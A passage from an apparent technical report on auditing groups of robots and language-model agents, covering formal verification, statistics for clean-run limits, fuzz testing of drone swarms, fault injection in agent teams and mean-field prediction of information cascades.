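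The example is a weak test of the gathering rule because it sets β to 0. No robot can have fewer than zero neighbours, so the rule for turning back never applies and, unsurprisingly, the robots fail to stay together. The example does show how one check can replace an endless series of checks.

*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015), also by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, provides a more informative case. Dixon and colleagues had found that two robots following a similar rule never lost contact for good, but three could. That left open whether a larger swarm would solve the problem. Kouvaros and Lomuscio used a related method to search for a cutoff, a size from which the answer stays the same as the swarm grows. Their program took about nine minutes to find a cutoff of three robots. The property of never losing contact for good holds for two robots but fails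 for one and for three or more.

Checking each number of robots in turn could not have proved this, and it soon becomes impractical. The model had 423 possible states with one robot, 177,243 with three and about 2.8 × 10³⁴ with five. With seven robots, the check did not finish in the time allowed.

Such proofs depend on strong assumptions. The search for a cutoff may never end, because some systems have none, as *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) notes. Whether a proof is possible can also depend on when the agents act. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that move around a ring of any size. It shows that a program can always decide whether a safety property holds if the robots act at the same time, but that no program can do so in every case if they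 act at different times, as software agents usually do.

Language-model agents do not meet the first requirement, a complete description of one agent, because an agent's state includes all the text in its context and nobody has written down the rules for how it picks its next action. The model-written programs in Willis and colleagues' experiment come much closer, because their rules are explicit and they react to little more than a count of cooperators. An auditor might be able to prove something about a group of these programs, but the proof would not cover other programs the same model might write.

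### Adding probabilities

Robots often act partly at random, so a property may hold only most of the time. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an outcome is across all possible runs. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used a program called PRISM to do this for robots that search for food and return it to a nest (*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*).

Each robot is in one of five states, such as searching or resting. Tracking 100 robots separately would give 5¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 8 × 10⁶⁹, even without the timers that limit how long a robot stays in a state. Counting only how many robots are in each state reduces this to about 4.6 million. Konur and colleagues write that without this step they could not have analysed even tens of robots. But the model moves the expected number of robots from state to state, rounded to whole robots, so an auditor using it would miss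 unusually unlucky runs, which may be the ones that fail.

*Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2018) extends the threshold method to agents that act at random. Its example is a group of simulated ants that must visit every cell of a grid within a time limit. In a large enough group, at least one ant will almost certainly take each possible path. The method calculates how many ants this requires, much as one might calculate how many packets of collectable cards to buy to complete a set.

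| Grid | Ants sufficient for 50% success | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 20 | 38 | 51 |
| 5 by 5 | 85 | 145 | 183 |
| 10 by 10 | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Fewer ants might also succeed, since the method does not search for the smallest number. The threshold calculation timed out on the largest grid. Later work has combined such calculations with simulation. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), for example, used PRISM to calculate the probability that a robot enters a restricted zone around a fire exit.

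### How many runs to make

For most software agents, the evidence has to come from repeated runs. Each run counts as one observation, however many agents it includes, because the agents in a run influence one another. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) gives the example of a network simulation that sends a million data packets in a single run. Treating the packets as independent results is an error called pseudoreplication, which makes the findings look far more certain than they are. The safe approach is to summarise each run in one number, such as its highest failure rate, and compare those numbers.

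A standard formula shows how little the extra agents add. If the results of N agents in a run have correlation ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent observations. With ρ = 0.5, 100 agents are worth about two. If the whole group always settles on the same convention, ρ is 1 and they are worth exactly one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) applies the same correction to language-model agents that debate a question. It found that output per agent fell much faster with group size than in three sets of data on people. By its estimate, ten debating agents achieve at most about 1.3 times as much as one.

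Separate runs can also share too much to count as independent. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports 468 runs but uses only three random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. Each seed fixed the agents' dispositions, their opening positions and the networks that connected them. The paper therefore does not count runs with the same seed as independent replications and warns that its margins of error are probably too narrow. The largest groups in Willis and colleagues' experiment have a similar problem, because two all-Collective groups of 256 drawn from the same 512 strategies share about 128 of them. By contrast, *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) ran a simulated online forum 30 times, with a different seed each time, because variation between runs was one of the things it set out to measure.

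The earlier figure of 59 clean runs for a limit of 5% comes from a general rule. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence, roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have never seen it.

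| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For a limit of 1%, the exact number of clean trials is 299, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) also gives for tests of harmful output. A two-sided interval, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end, gives a slightly higher limit for the same data. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), which tested robot skills, uses this method and reports a limit of 3.6% for 100 clean trials.

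That paper also shows how often a skill can pass by luck. A skill that causes a safety stop in 1% of trials has a 37% chance of completing 100 trials without one. At 3%, the chance is 5%. When the researchers repeated four borderline tests with 300 new layouts each, the stop rates ranged from almost zero to somewhere between 3% and 4%, so one of the original failures was probably bad luck.

A published failure rate of 0% therefore means little unless the number of runs is also reported. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes this point about AI developers' safety reports and adds that repeated attempts at one task cannot replace independent trials. For example, running a population through the same outage a hundred times would provide little evidence about other outages.

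The same reasoning works for measurements such as recovery time. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2020) proposes drawing test conditions at random and reporting a limit that holds in most cases. Its example is software that recovers from a server failure in under 42 seconds on average in 97% of cases, with 95% confidence. In the simplest version, the auditor makes 99 random runs and uses the slowest recovery as the limit, since 0.97⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The number of runs does not depend on how complicated the software is, but the limit is valid only if the tests are drawn from the same range of conditions that the software will meet in use.

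All these limits apply only to the populations tested, so 3,000 clean runs with 50 agents do not give a limit for 60 agents. Testing four sizes in five mixtures means testing 20 populations. A 5% limit for each population requires 59 clean runs per population, or 1,180 in total. A 0.1% limit requires about 3,000 per population, or about 60,000 in total.

Auditors can use fewer runs by drawing the size and mixture at random for each one. This puts an upper bound on the average failure rate across all 20 populations, but it can miss a single bad population. If one of the 20 fails in 10% of its runs and the others never fail, the average rate is 0.5%, and 100 random runs have a 61% chance of producing no failures.

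## Searching for the conditions that set off a group failure

Random runs are good for estimating how often a population fails, but a slow way to find out what makes it fail. Suppose a failure needs five conditions at once, such as a certain number of agents and length of outage, and each condition has ten possible settings. Only one combination in 100,000 sets off the failure, so an auditor who draws combinations at random will need 100,000 runs on average. If each run also showed how many of the five settings were right, the auditor could adjust one condition at a time and would need at most 50 runs.

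Guided search relies on a graded score of this kind. A program runs a test, scores how close the group came to failing, changes the test and runs it again, keeping the changes that bring failure closer. In the retry example, a suitable score is the number of failed requests during the outage as a percentage of the tipping value, above which the backlog grows. With a one-minute outage, the score is 10% for 10 agents, 82% for 50, 98% for 55 and 102% for 56. The first three tests pass, but the rising score shows that adding agents brings the group closer to failure.

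This score is easy to choose because the mechanism is already known, which is not the case in most populations. Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues (2026) reviewed 247 papers on robot testing in *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, and point out that robots operate in such varied conditions that possible failures are hard to anticipate. Most methods for searching for failures in robot groups run in simulation, where thousands of tests are practical. They differ in what they vary and in how they score a run.

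### Varying the other agents, the tasks and the surroundings

The earliest of these methods use evolutionary algorithms, which start with random tests, keep the highest-scoring ones, and make new tests by combining parts of two old ones or changing a detail of one.

Kidney and Denzinger (2006), in *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, evolved agents that share the environment with the agents under test. The team under test was two simulated rescue robots that students had programmed to dig earthquake survivors out of rubble. Some of the rubble needed several robots digging at once. Kidney and Denzinger added two tester robots, each following a fixed list of 50 actions. They ran one search for lists that helped the students' team and another for lists that kept its score as low as possible. In the second search, some changes to the lists targeted the action just before the students'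 team scored a point.

| World | Team alone | With a second copy of the team | With the most helpful testers | With the most obstructive testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed 1 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Designed 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Designed 3 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 1 |
| Random 1 | 11 | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| Random 2 | 12 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Random 3 | 14 | 11 | 16 | 10 |

The low scores in the first and third designed worlds revealed a fault. When a tester came near, the students' robots did not try to dig out survivors they could have rescued by themselves. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had enough time and energy for more rescues. In the other worlds they detected that no help was coming and carried on alone. The testers were much simpler than the robots they tested, since they only had to produce one bad situation. Kidney and Denzinger did not compare the evolved lists with an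 equal number of random ones, so their results do not show how much the evolution contributed.

Hudson, Denzinger and colleagues (2009), in *Testing Self-Organizing Emergent Systems by Learning of Event Sequences*, varied the tasks instead. Two simulated vehicles collected and delivered packages on a 10-by-10 grid, coordinating through digital scents modelled on the chemicals that insects use. Each waiting package gave off a scent that spread across the grid, and each vehicle headed for the package it rated most useful. The search evolved lists of jobs and the times when the system received them. It scored each list by the extra distance the vehicles drove, relative to the best route a separate program could find.

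For lists of four to ten jobs, the evolved tests made the vehicles drive about 3.5 times the shortest possible distance on average. In the worst case, with four jobs, they drove 76.2 units when 15.3 would have been enough, because each vehicle had set out for a package that the other then claimed. But on the shortest route, one vehicle did all four jobs in the reverse of the order they were announced, which would have required knowing about them in advance. The ratio therefore reflects both poor coordination and a lack of advance knowledge that no system could avoid.

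A second experiment separated the two. Hudson and colleagues added an adviser program that learned which jobs recurred and told particular vehicles to ignore some of them. The search then evolved pairs of job lists, the first for the system to adapt to and the second to run afterwards. On the second list, the vehicles drove about twice as far as they did without the adviser. In one case, the adviser had told a vehicle to ignore jobs from a certain place, so the other vehicle had to make a separate trip for a job the first could easily have done.

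*Evolving Test Environments to Identify Faults in Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Wei, Timmis and Alexander, 2017) describes an evolutionary search over obstacle layouts. Ten simulated robots had to cross a 6-by-6-metre arena as a flock, and the search changed the position, size and angle of the obstacles, always leaving a way through. The score combined two group-level variables. Alignment is 1 when all the robots face the same way and 0 when half face north and half south. The other variable measured how far the flock had split into separate clusters.

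Wei and colleagues sorted the splits into 20 types by the difference in speed and direction between the parts. In 8,000 runs each, the evolved layouts produced 17 of the types and random layouts produced 9, all among those 17. The types describe how a flock splits, so the 17 could have fewer underlying causes. The score also suits only groups that are supposed to stay together. A swarm that divides on purpose to search a large area would count as a failure.

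### SwarmFlawFinder and the degree of causal contribution

Jung, Ahad and colleagues (2022) designed *SwarmFlawFinder* to work for swarms with different tasks. They started from fuzz testing, in which a program feeds software many automatically varied inputs. Ordinary fuzz testing is guided by code coverage, the share of the software's instructions or branches that the tests have run. When an input reaches new code, the program varies that input further.

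Code coverage is little help in testing a swarm because a drone's control program repeats the same loop throughout the flight. A few flights run nearly all of the code, whatever the swarm does. The drones' behaviour depends mostly on numbers such as positions and distances. Comparing flight paths does not work either, because even two runs of the same test produce different paths.

Jung and colleagues instead measured what influences each drone. Their tests add an intruder, a drone that approaches the swarm without ramming it. They describe it as an attacker, but a passing drone from another operator could set off the same failures by accident. The calculation, repeated throughout the flight, has four steps:

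1. Record where a drone goes next with everything present.
2. Remove one object, such as the intruder, an obstacle or another member of the swarm, and work out where the drone would go instead. This is a counterfactual run.
3. Measure the distance between the two positions, put the object back and repeat the process for every other object.
4. Divide each distance by the sum of all the distances. The result is that object's degree of causal contribution to the drone's movement.

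Suppose a drone's next position shifts by 6 cm without the intruder, 3 cm without its neighbour and 1 cm without the obstacle. The contributions are then 60%, 30% and 10%.

Over a whole flight, these percentages form a series for each drone, which the program compares with those from earlier tests. If the pattern is new, the next test moves the intruder's starting point only slightly, to explore similar situations. If the pattern is familiar, the next test moves the starting point further and gives the intruder a different manoeuvre, such as chasing one drone or flying between two. Jung and colleagues set the threshold for a familiar pattern by running one test 100 times and taking the lowest similarity between the runs.

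The search therefore prioritises unfamiliar behaviour and does not measure how close a flight came to failing. A near miss gets priority only if its pattern of influence is new.

Jung and colleagues tested four published swarm algorithms for 24 hours each. They counted a mission as failed if a drone crashed into an obstacle or another drone, or if the mission took more than about twice its usual time. They also ran a version without the causal measure, which tried similar tests after a failure and very different ones after a success.

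| Algorithm | Task | Drones | Flaws found with the causal measure | Flaws found without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Swarm | Fly to a destination in formation | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| SocraticSwarm | Search an area together | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Sciadro | Search for scattered targets | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Pietro's algorithm | Search and rescue | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | | | 42 | 23 |

The developers of the algorithms confirmed all 42 flaws, which Jung and colleagues traced to 15 root causes. Random testing found more than half of the flaws, and it found 33 when the researchers confined it to the area that the guided search had explored. The other nine depended on exact timing, such as an intruder approaching from a certain position while the swarm was turning.

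On Adaptive Swarm, the guided search found 20 flaws and the confined random search found 16, even though the random search produced more failed missions (1,589 against 1,554). An auditor should therefore judge a search by how many different flaws it finds, rather than by how many missions fail.

### How adding forces can cause a crash

One of the flaws in Adaptive Swarm shows how sensible rules can combine badly. Each drone sets its direction by adding a pull toward its destination to pushes away from obstacles and other drones. Suppose the destination is to the east and pulls with a force of 1. An obstacle to the north pushes the drone south with a force of 1, and an intruder to the south pushes it north with a force of 2. The sum is 1 east and 1 north, so the drone flies north-east and gets closer to the obstacle.

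In the test, the intruder flew between the leader and one of its followers, and the leader moved into the path of an obstacle that the swarm could normally avoid. Jung and colleagues reproduced the crash with four real drones. The drones were carrying an object on strings, so the collision brought down the whole swarm. Each avoidance force was correct by itself, so a test with only one thing to avoid would have missed the problem.

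Other flaws involved measuring progress and assigning tasks rather than steering. Adaptive Swarm measured its progress by the average position of its drones, so the leader kept going while one drone was stuck behind a wall. SocraticSwarm could assign a task to a drone that had already crashed, then wait forever for the result. Software agents that divide up work could make the same mistake.

Fixing one group failure can make another more common. The proposed fix for the crash was to let drones react to objects from further away. With a similar fix, for drones that reacted too weakly to obstacles, 453 missions stalled because a drone had fallen behind, up from 242. When Jung and colleagues applied all their fixes to Adaptive Swarm together, some missions still stalled, and they had to weaken two of the fixes before a new 24-hour search found no failures. After a repair, an auditor should therefore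 repeat the whole search as well as the test that revealed the flaw.

### RSFuzz and the distance from a broken rule

In *RSFuzz*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) returned to scoring how close a swarm is to failing. The score depends on the margin by which each drone meets five rules: keep a minimum distance from obstacles, stay below a maximum speed, stay below a maximum acceleration, stay neither too close to nor too far from neighbours, and keep moving towards the goal. For example, if drones must stay at least 0.2 metres from obstacles, a drone 0.5 metres away has a margin of 0.3 metres. The program scales the five margins, adds them up for each drone and averages the totals over the swarm.

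The intruder targets the most influential drone, judged by how many neighbours it has, how close they are and how well connected they are. The program tries several positions for the intruder near that drone, simulates the swarm's next move for each, and picks the one with the lowest score. It repeats this throughout the mission, whereas SwarmFlawFinder's intruder keeps to one manoeuvre.

Targeting and scoring found far more failures together than separately. In 2,000 missions with four Adaptive Swarm drones, random targets and positions led to 278 failures. Targeting alone raised this to 373, scoring alone to 514, and both together to 1,803.

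Zhou and colleagues mainly criticise SwarmFlawFinder for the amount of computation it needs. A mission with 1,400 time steps and 19 objects to remove needs 1,400 × 19 = 26,600 extra calculations for a single test. Because this figure is a simple product, doubling the mission's length only doubles it, although they say the computation grows exponentially with the size of the swarm and the length of the mission. RSFuzz was modestly faster in their measurements. With four drones, 2,000 missions took 44 hours with RSFuzz and 54 with SwarmFlawFinder. With fifteen, they took 67 and 82 hours. A second version of RSFuzz was more than twice as fast, but it let the intruder appear instantly at any position, which no real drone can do.

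The two methods also found different flaws. On Adaptive Swarm, RSFuzz found 24 flaws and SwarmFlawFinder 20, but RSFuzz missed all three in which the swarm stalled or was too slow. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the many obstacles, which led the search towards crashes that ended missions before they could run out of time. The scoring formula may also have contributed. As printed, its progress term is lowest when the swarm advances fastest, so a search for low scores would favour fast missions. Zhou and colleagues suggest giving progress more weight when looking for delays. An auditor could also run a separate search for each rule, so that easily triggered failures do not draw the search away from the others.

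### Searches and injected faults in groups of language-model agents

The closest equivalent for language-model agents is a tool that Hui, Li and colleagues (2026) tested on 16 small open-source applications in *FLARE*. One application makes short videos with four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. The director was supposed to make the video and then end the job, but the settings did not let any agent speak twice in a row, so the team went into an endless loop even though each agent could do its own part.

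FLARE uses a language model to read an application's code and list what each agent should do, the order in which agents may speak and when the work should end. It then varies the model behind one of the agents, the randomness of that agent's answers or, if the application allows it, the order in which agents start. It keeps the user's request the same so that the same requirements apply to every test. Two other language-model agents search the test records for broken requirements, one proposing failures and the other checking them.

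FLARE guides its search by tracking how many of the agents' behaviours and permitted speaking orders it has covered. It covered 96.9% of these orders, compared with 87.4% for the best existing tool, and revealed 56 previously unknown failures (the paper's introduction gives 61). But coverage of speaking orders has the same weakness as code coverage in a swarm. If an application has a fixed speaking order, a single normal run achieves full coverage, and the measure cannot then guide the search towards new interactions.

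Most other work on these systems uses fault injection, in which the tester deliberately introduces a fault and follows its effects. For *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed, shortened or altered messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks, three ways of connecting the agents and three models, and ran each task with and without the fault.

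About 80% of the 15,882 faults that reached their target ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, meaning the agents carried on without rejecting the message or stopping. The silent share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the final handover of evidence was lost or missed its deadline. Agents notice a missing message more easily than a readable one that lacks something important. Certain tasks required the final answer to include its supporting evidence, so some of these failures involve missing evidence rather than wrong answers.

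The effect of a lost message depended on whether the agents could get the information again. In one set of website administration tasks, Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs in which an agent lost a result while it was still using the site. The agent later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed. When the result was lost at the final handover, after the agent had finished with the site, none of the 110 matching runs succeeded.

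A second route for the evidence also helped. Teams in which the worker also sent its evidence straight to the deciding agent succeeded in 53.0% of runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the other two arrangements. Switching to this arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of comparable failures, while switching models fixed less than 5%. The injected faults left the second copy intact, so the result mainly shows the value of a spare route, and the protection failed when a fault reached every route.

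This study tested a fixed list of faults rather than searching for the most damaging ones. A list is practical for a team of three or four agents, but not for a large network. If 50 agents can all message one another, there are 2,450 one-way links and about three million pairs of links that could fail together. The results suggest that a search could start with information that only one agent holds and passes on only once.

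To see what a fault caused, an auditor has to compare runs that differ only in that fault. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can inject faults into messages, model calls and tool calls and record matching runs, but users still have to compare the records themselves. If a program draws random faults from one sequence of random numbers, an extra action by one agent shifts all the later draws, and the two runs no longer have the same faults. *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) avoids this by using keyed randomness, which keeps the schedule of faults the same whatever calls each system makes.

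The faults should also be realistic. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix of tool faults on 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes in 1,774 open-source projects. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also imitates failures found in live systems. Both test individual agents that use tools, but an auditor could apply the same faults to a whole population.

### Choosing a score for software agents

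Software agents have no position in space, so a search needs other measures of how near the group is to failing. The robot scores have plausible counterparts:

| Measure for robots | Possible measure for software agents |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest obstacle | Spare capacity on a shared server |
| How far the swarm has split up | How many agents hold each competing view |
| Progress towards the goal | Tasks finished per minute |
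| Change in a drone's next position when one object is absent | Change in an agent's next action when another agent's messages are absent |

The last measure would adapt the degree of causal contribution to language-model agents. The auditor would give an agent the same context with and without one neighbour's messages and compare what it does next. Because the model's choices are partly random, each version needs many repeats. With 50 repeats of each, measuring one neighbour's influence on one decision takes 100 model calls.

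The main obstacle is the number of model calls a search requires. If each of 50 agents calls its model once a minute, a one-hour run takes 3,000 calls, and a search of 2,000 runs takes 6 million. Repeating every run 50 times, with a different agent left out each time, would raise the total to 300 million. Auditors can reduce the number of calls by searching with simple stand-ins, such as the simulated agents that Flint and colleagues built from measured choice probabilities, and using the real models only to confirm the most promising conditions.

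A search can also flag a condition as dangerous when the failure happened by chance. The four-drone swarm in the RSFuzz tests failed in one of 50 missions flown without an intruder. At that rate, about 40 of 2,000 missions would fail by chance, and a search that keeps the worst results would keep many of them. Kidney and Denzinger's method deals with this by running a test several times when its outcome varies and adding up the scores. For language-model agents, the auditor should also rerun any failed test with new random seeds, both with and without the suspected condition.

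A confirmed failure does not show how often the population would fail in use. RSFuzz made 90% of missions fail by positioning the intruder to cause as much trouble as possible. After a search finds a dangerous condition, the auditor still has to estimate how often that condition occurs, using operating records or random runs under realistic conditions.

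## Predicting the group from measurements of single agents

To save model calls, an auditor can measure how one agent reacts to each situation it could meet, then calculate what a population of such agents would do instead of running the whole population. Such measurements are hard to make with people, who remember earlier questions and may act differently in a laboratory. An auditor can reset a language-model agent after every question, put it in the same situation thousands of times and change one detail at a time.

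Two measurements were enough in the retry example, where the agents follow a fixed rule. Language-model agents don't follow a fixed rule, so the auditor has to measure a probability for each situation. Baumann and Starnini measured these probabilities for posts that spread through a social network, then compared the spread calculated from them with full simulations.

### One agent's response to its contacts

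Each agent in the study follows k accounts, called its contacts. Whenever another contact shares a post, the agent learns how many have done so and decides whether to share it too. The response function f(m, k) is the probability that the agent shares the post upon learning that m of its k contacts have shared it.

The model was prompted to act as a social media user who tries to maximise engagement. Given the text of a post and the numbers m and k, it had to answer yes or no. Of the four posts, one called for limiting migration, one for stopping it, one for defunding the police and one for a universal right to own a gun.

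Baumann and Starnini used mistral:7b, a small model with public weights. They queried it 200 times for each combination of post, m and k, which gives a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post. The number of queries grows with the square of the largest k, because m can take more values when an agent has more contacts.

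An agent's probability of sharing a post depended on both how many of its contacts had shared it and how many contacts it had. An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with a probability of at most 0.01. When it saw the same fraction share, but 20 of 100, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. With 20 contacts, an agent became more likely than not to share once about six or seven had done so, while with 152 contacts this took about 12 to 18.

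### From single decisions to a cascade

A cascade starts from a seed, the agents who share the post at the outset. To calculate how far it spreads, Baumann and Starnini used a theory that Gleeson and Cahalane published in 2007. It works as follows:

1. Allow for repeated chances. An agent that declines can reconsider each time another contact shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have is one minus the probability that it declined every time:

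   F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

2. Replace particular contacts with an average one. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. The calculation treats an agent's contacts as independent, each having shared with probability q. This makes it a mean-field prediction.

3. Solve for q. The agent at the end of a link has shared either because it was in the seed or because its other k − 1 contacts led it to. If s is the seed's share of the population, then

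   q = s + (1 − s) × (the average of F over those other contacts).

The average covers every value of m that could arise by chance and every value of k in the network. Agents with many contacts get more weight because more links lead to them. The analyst starts with q = 0, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new q, and repeats until q stops changing.

4. Find the size of the cascade by taking the same kind of average for a randomly chosen agent, this time over all k of its contacts.

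Suppose every agent has three contacts, and shares with probability 0.2 when one of them has shared, 0.75 when two have and 1 when all three have. F is then 0.2, 0.8 and 1. With a seed of 5%, the equation becomes

q = 0.05 + 0.95 × [2q(1 − q) × 0.2 + q² × 0.8].

Successive values of q are 5%, 7.0%, 7.8% and 8.2%, and q settles at 8.5%. The last step gives a cascade of about 11% of the agents, roughly twice the seed. The same measurements can be used for any other network, as long as they cover the numbers of contacts that agents have in it.

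### Comparison with full simulations

Baumann and Starnini tested the method on three kinds of network, each with 1,000 agents. Two were random networks, with an average of two and five contacts per agent. In the third, which was much more uneven, most agents had three to five contacts but the best connected had up to 155. The table gives the smallest seed from which, according to the calculation, a post reaches half of the agents:

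| Post | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

The full simulations queried the model for every decision and ran 100 cascades for each seed size. On the denser random network, the tipping points of the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6%, close to the calculated range of 5.8% to 21.1%. On the uneven network, they ranged from 5.6% to 14.7%, slightly above the calculated values. Baumann and Starnini attribute the differences near the tipping points to the limited size of the networks.

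The post about the police spread slightly earlier in the full simulations than predicted from the measured responses. So did the post about limiting migration, though the difference was smaller. There is no obvious cause, since the agents received the same prompts in both settings.

Otherwise, one would expect close agreement, because the agents' decisions depended only on the post, m and k, and the researchers had measured the response to all three. The test shows that the calculation works when the measurement is complete, but not that an auditor could measure a more realistic agent completely.

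### When one sharing contact is enough

The gun post set off a cascade in the sparse network from a far smaller seed than the other posts did. A condition that Duncan Watts published in 2002 explains the difference. A tiny seed can spread through a large network if each new sharer, acting alone, triggers more than one further sharer on average.

Checking the condition requires calculating a product for the agent at the end of each link. For an agent with k contacts, the product is f(1, k), the probability that one sharing contact is enough to make it share, times k − 1, the number of other contacts it could pass the post to. An agent with three contacts shared the gun post with probability 0.82 after one of them had, which gives 0.82 × 2 = 1.64. For the police post the probability was 0.23, which gives 0.46. Averaged over all links in the sparse network, the product was 0.79 for the gun post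 and between 0.03 and 0.33 for the other three.

Since 0.79 is below 1, a chain started by a single sharer eventually dies out, but it first grows to about 1 + 0.79 + 0.79² + … = 4.8 agents, compared with at most 1.5 for the other posts. Chains from different seed agents soon meet, and agents then see two or more contacts share. In the calculation, a seed of 1.6% is enough for the gun post's reach to jump to about 73% of the network. Only about 80% of the agents in such a sparse random network belong to its main connected cluster, so the post reaches nearly everyone it can. In the full simulations, the post needed a seed of about 3% to reach half of the agents on average.

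The other three posts spread least easily on the sparse network. An auditor who tested only the denser network would have found that all four posts need a seed of at least 5%, and would have missed how easily the gun post spreads among agents with few contacts.

### What happens when the number of contacts is ignored

A simpler measurement would record only the fraction of contacts who have shared. To see what would be lost, Baumann and Starnini averaged their measured responses over all values of k and repeated the calculation.

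On the uneven network, the averaged response predicted that every post would tip from a seed of 1% or less, while the full response predicted seeds of 4.4% to 13.3%. The average counted each value of k once, so values of 10 or more made up 94% of it, although only 11% of agents had that many contacts. Well-connected agents share after a smaller fraction of their contacts have done so, and the average therefore overstated the agents' willingness to share.

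For the gun post on the sparse network, the error was in the opposite direction. The average gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.82, so the calculation missed the large cascade and underestimated its size by up to about 50 percentage points. Giving more weight to the most common values of k, or to the agents a cascade is most likely to reach, reduced the average error across all posts and networks but did not eliminate it.

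Measuring an agent's response in one large group is enough when every agent sees the whole group, as in the majority-following experiments of De Marzo and colleagues, but not when agents see different numbers of contacts. Baumann and Starnini gave every agent the response they had measured for 155 contacts. When they made it depend on the fraction of contacts who had shared a post, every post spread through every network from a seed of 0.5%, but when they used the number of sharers instead, the posts hardly spread at all.

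An auditor cannot correct the error from the shape of the network alone. The error disappears when all agents have the same number of contacts, and it generally grows as the numbers become more unequal. But on the same network, posts whose responses depended about equally strongly on k had errors that differed by a factor of about two. A cascade puts agents in only some of the possible situations, so an error in f(1, 3) matters a great deal on a sparse network, while an error in f(60, 100) has no effect if no agent has 100 contacts. Errors matter most near a tipping point, where one extra sharer can lead to many more. The auditor therefore has to measure how the response depends on k, and should measure it most precisely in the situations agents meet near the tipping point.

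### Agents with memory

The agents in these cascades have no memory of earlier decisions. An agent with a memory can be in many more situations. In the naming game of Flint and colleagues, each agent remembers its own word and its partner's from up to five encounters. With two words, an encounter has four possible outcomes, so there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible memories, including empty and partly filled ones. The researchers could test them all because they read the probability of each word directly from the model's output instead of repeating each question. A memory of ten encounters would raise the number to about 1.4 million, and ten words with five encounters would raise it to about 10 billion.

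Their mean-field calculation tracks the share of agents with each memory. Every encounter adds two words to an agent's memory and may push out the oldest two. These updates determine how quickly agents move from one memory to another. The calculation tests whether agreement on each word is stable, meaning the group would return to it after a few agents deviated. If only one word is stable, a large group ends up using it. If both are, the result depends on where the group starts. For Llama agents choosing between "less" and "more", the calculation found neither word stable, and large groups did fail to agree.

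The theory predicts a single winner only for large enough groups. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000 agents, depending on the model and the word pair. Below that size, the auditor can predict only how likely each outcome is. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, groups of eight GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" varied from run to run, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Its theory implies that chance matters less when groups are larger or messages carry more information, and more when each message changes an agent's behavior more strongly.

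De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, tried to manage with just two numbers. In their version of the game, an agent stores a list of words and answers yes or no when another agent proposes one. If it says yes, both agents drop all their other words. Let π be the probability of a yes to a word already on the list, and φ the probability of a yes to a new one. According to their mean-field theory, a large group comes to agree if

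3π − 2φ > 1.

The theory worked well for mistral:7b, with π near 1 and φ near 0, but less well for phi3:14b. At the most random output setting, phi3 had a π of about 0.30 and a φ near 0. This is just below the line, where the theory predicts that groups fail to agree, yet groups of 150 agents agreed. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that the failure would appear only in larger groups. At the least random setting, π was about 0.75, well above the line, but the agents' lists grew to about 34 words on average, and the agents converged so slowly that the simulations ended before they fully agreed. π and φ don't account for the length of the lists. The researchers measured π and φ during group runs, so this was not yet a prediction from single agents, although they propose measuring both with a few test prompts before deployment.

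### Contacts who meet again and again

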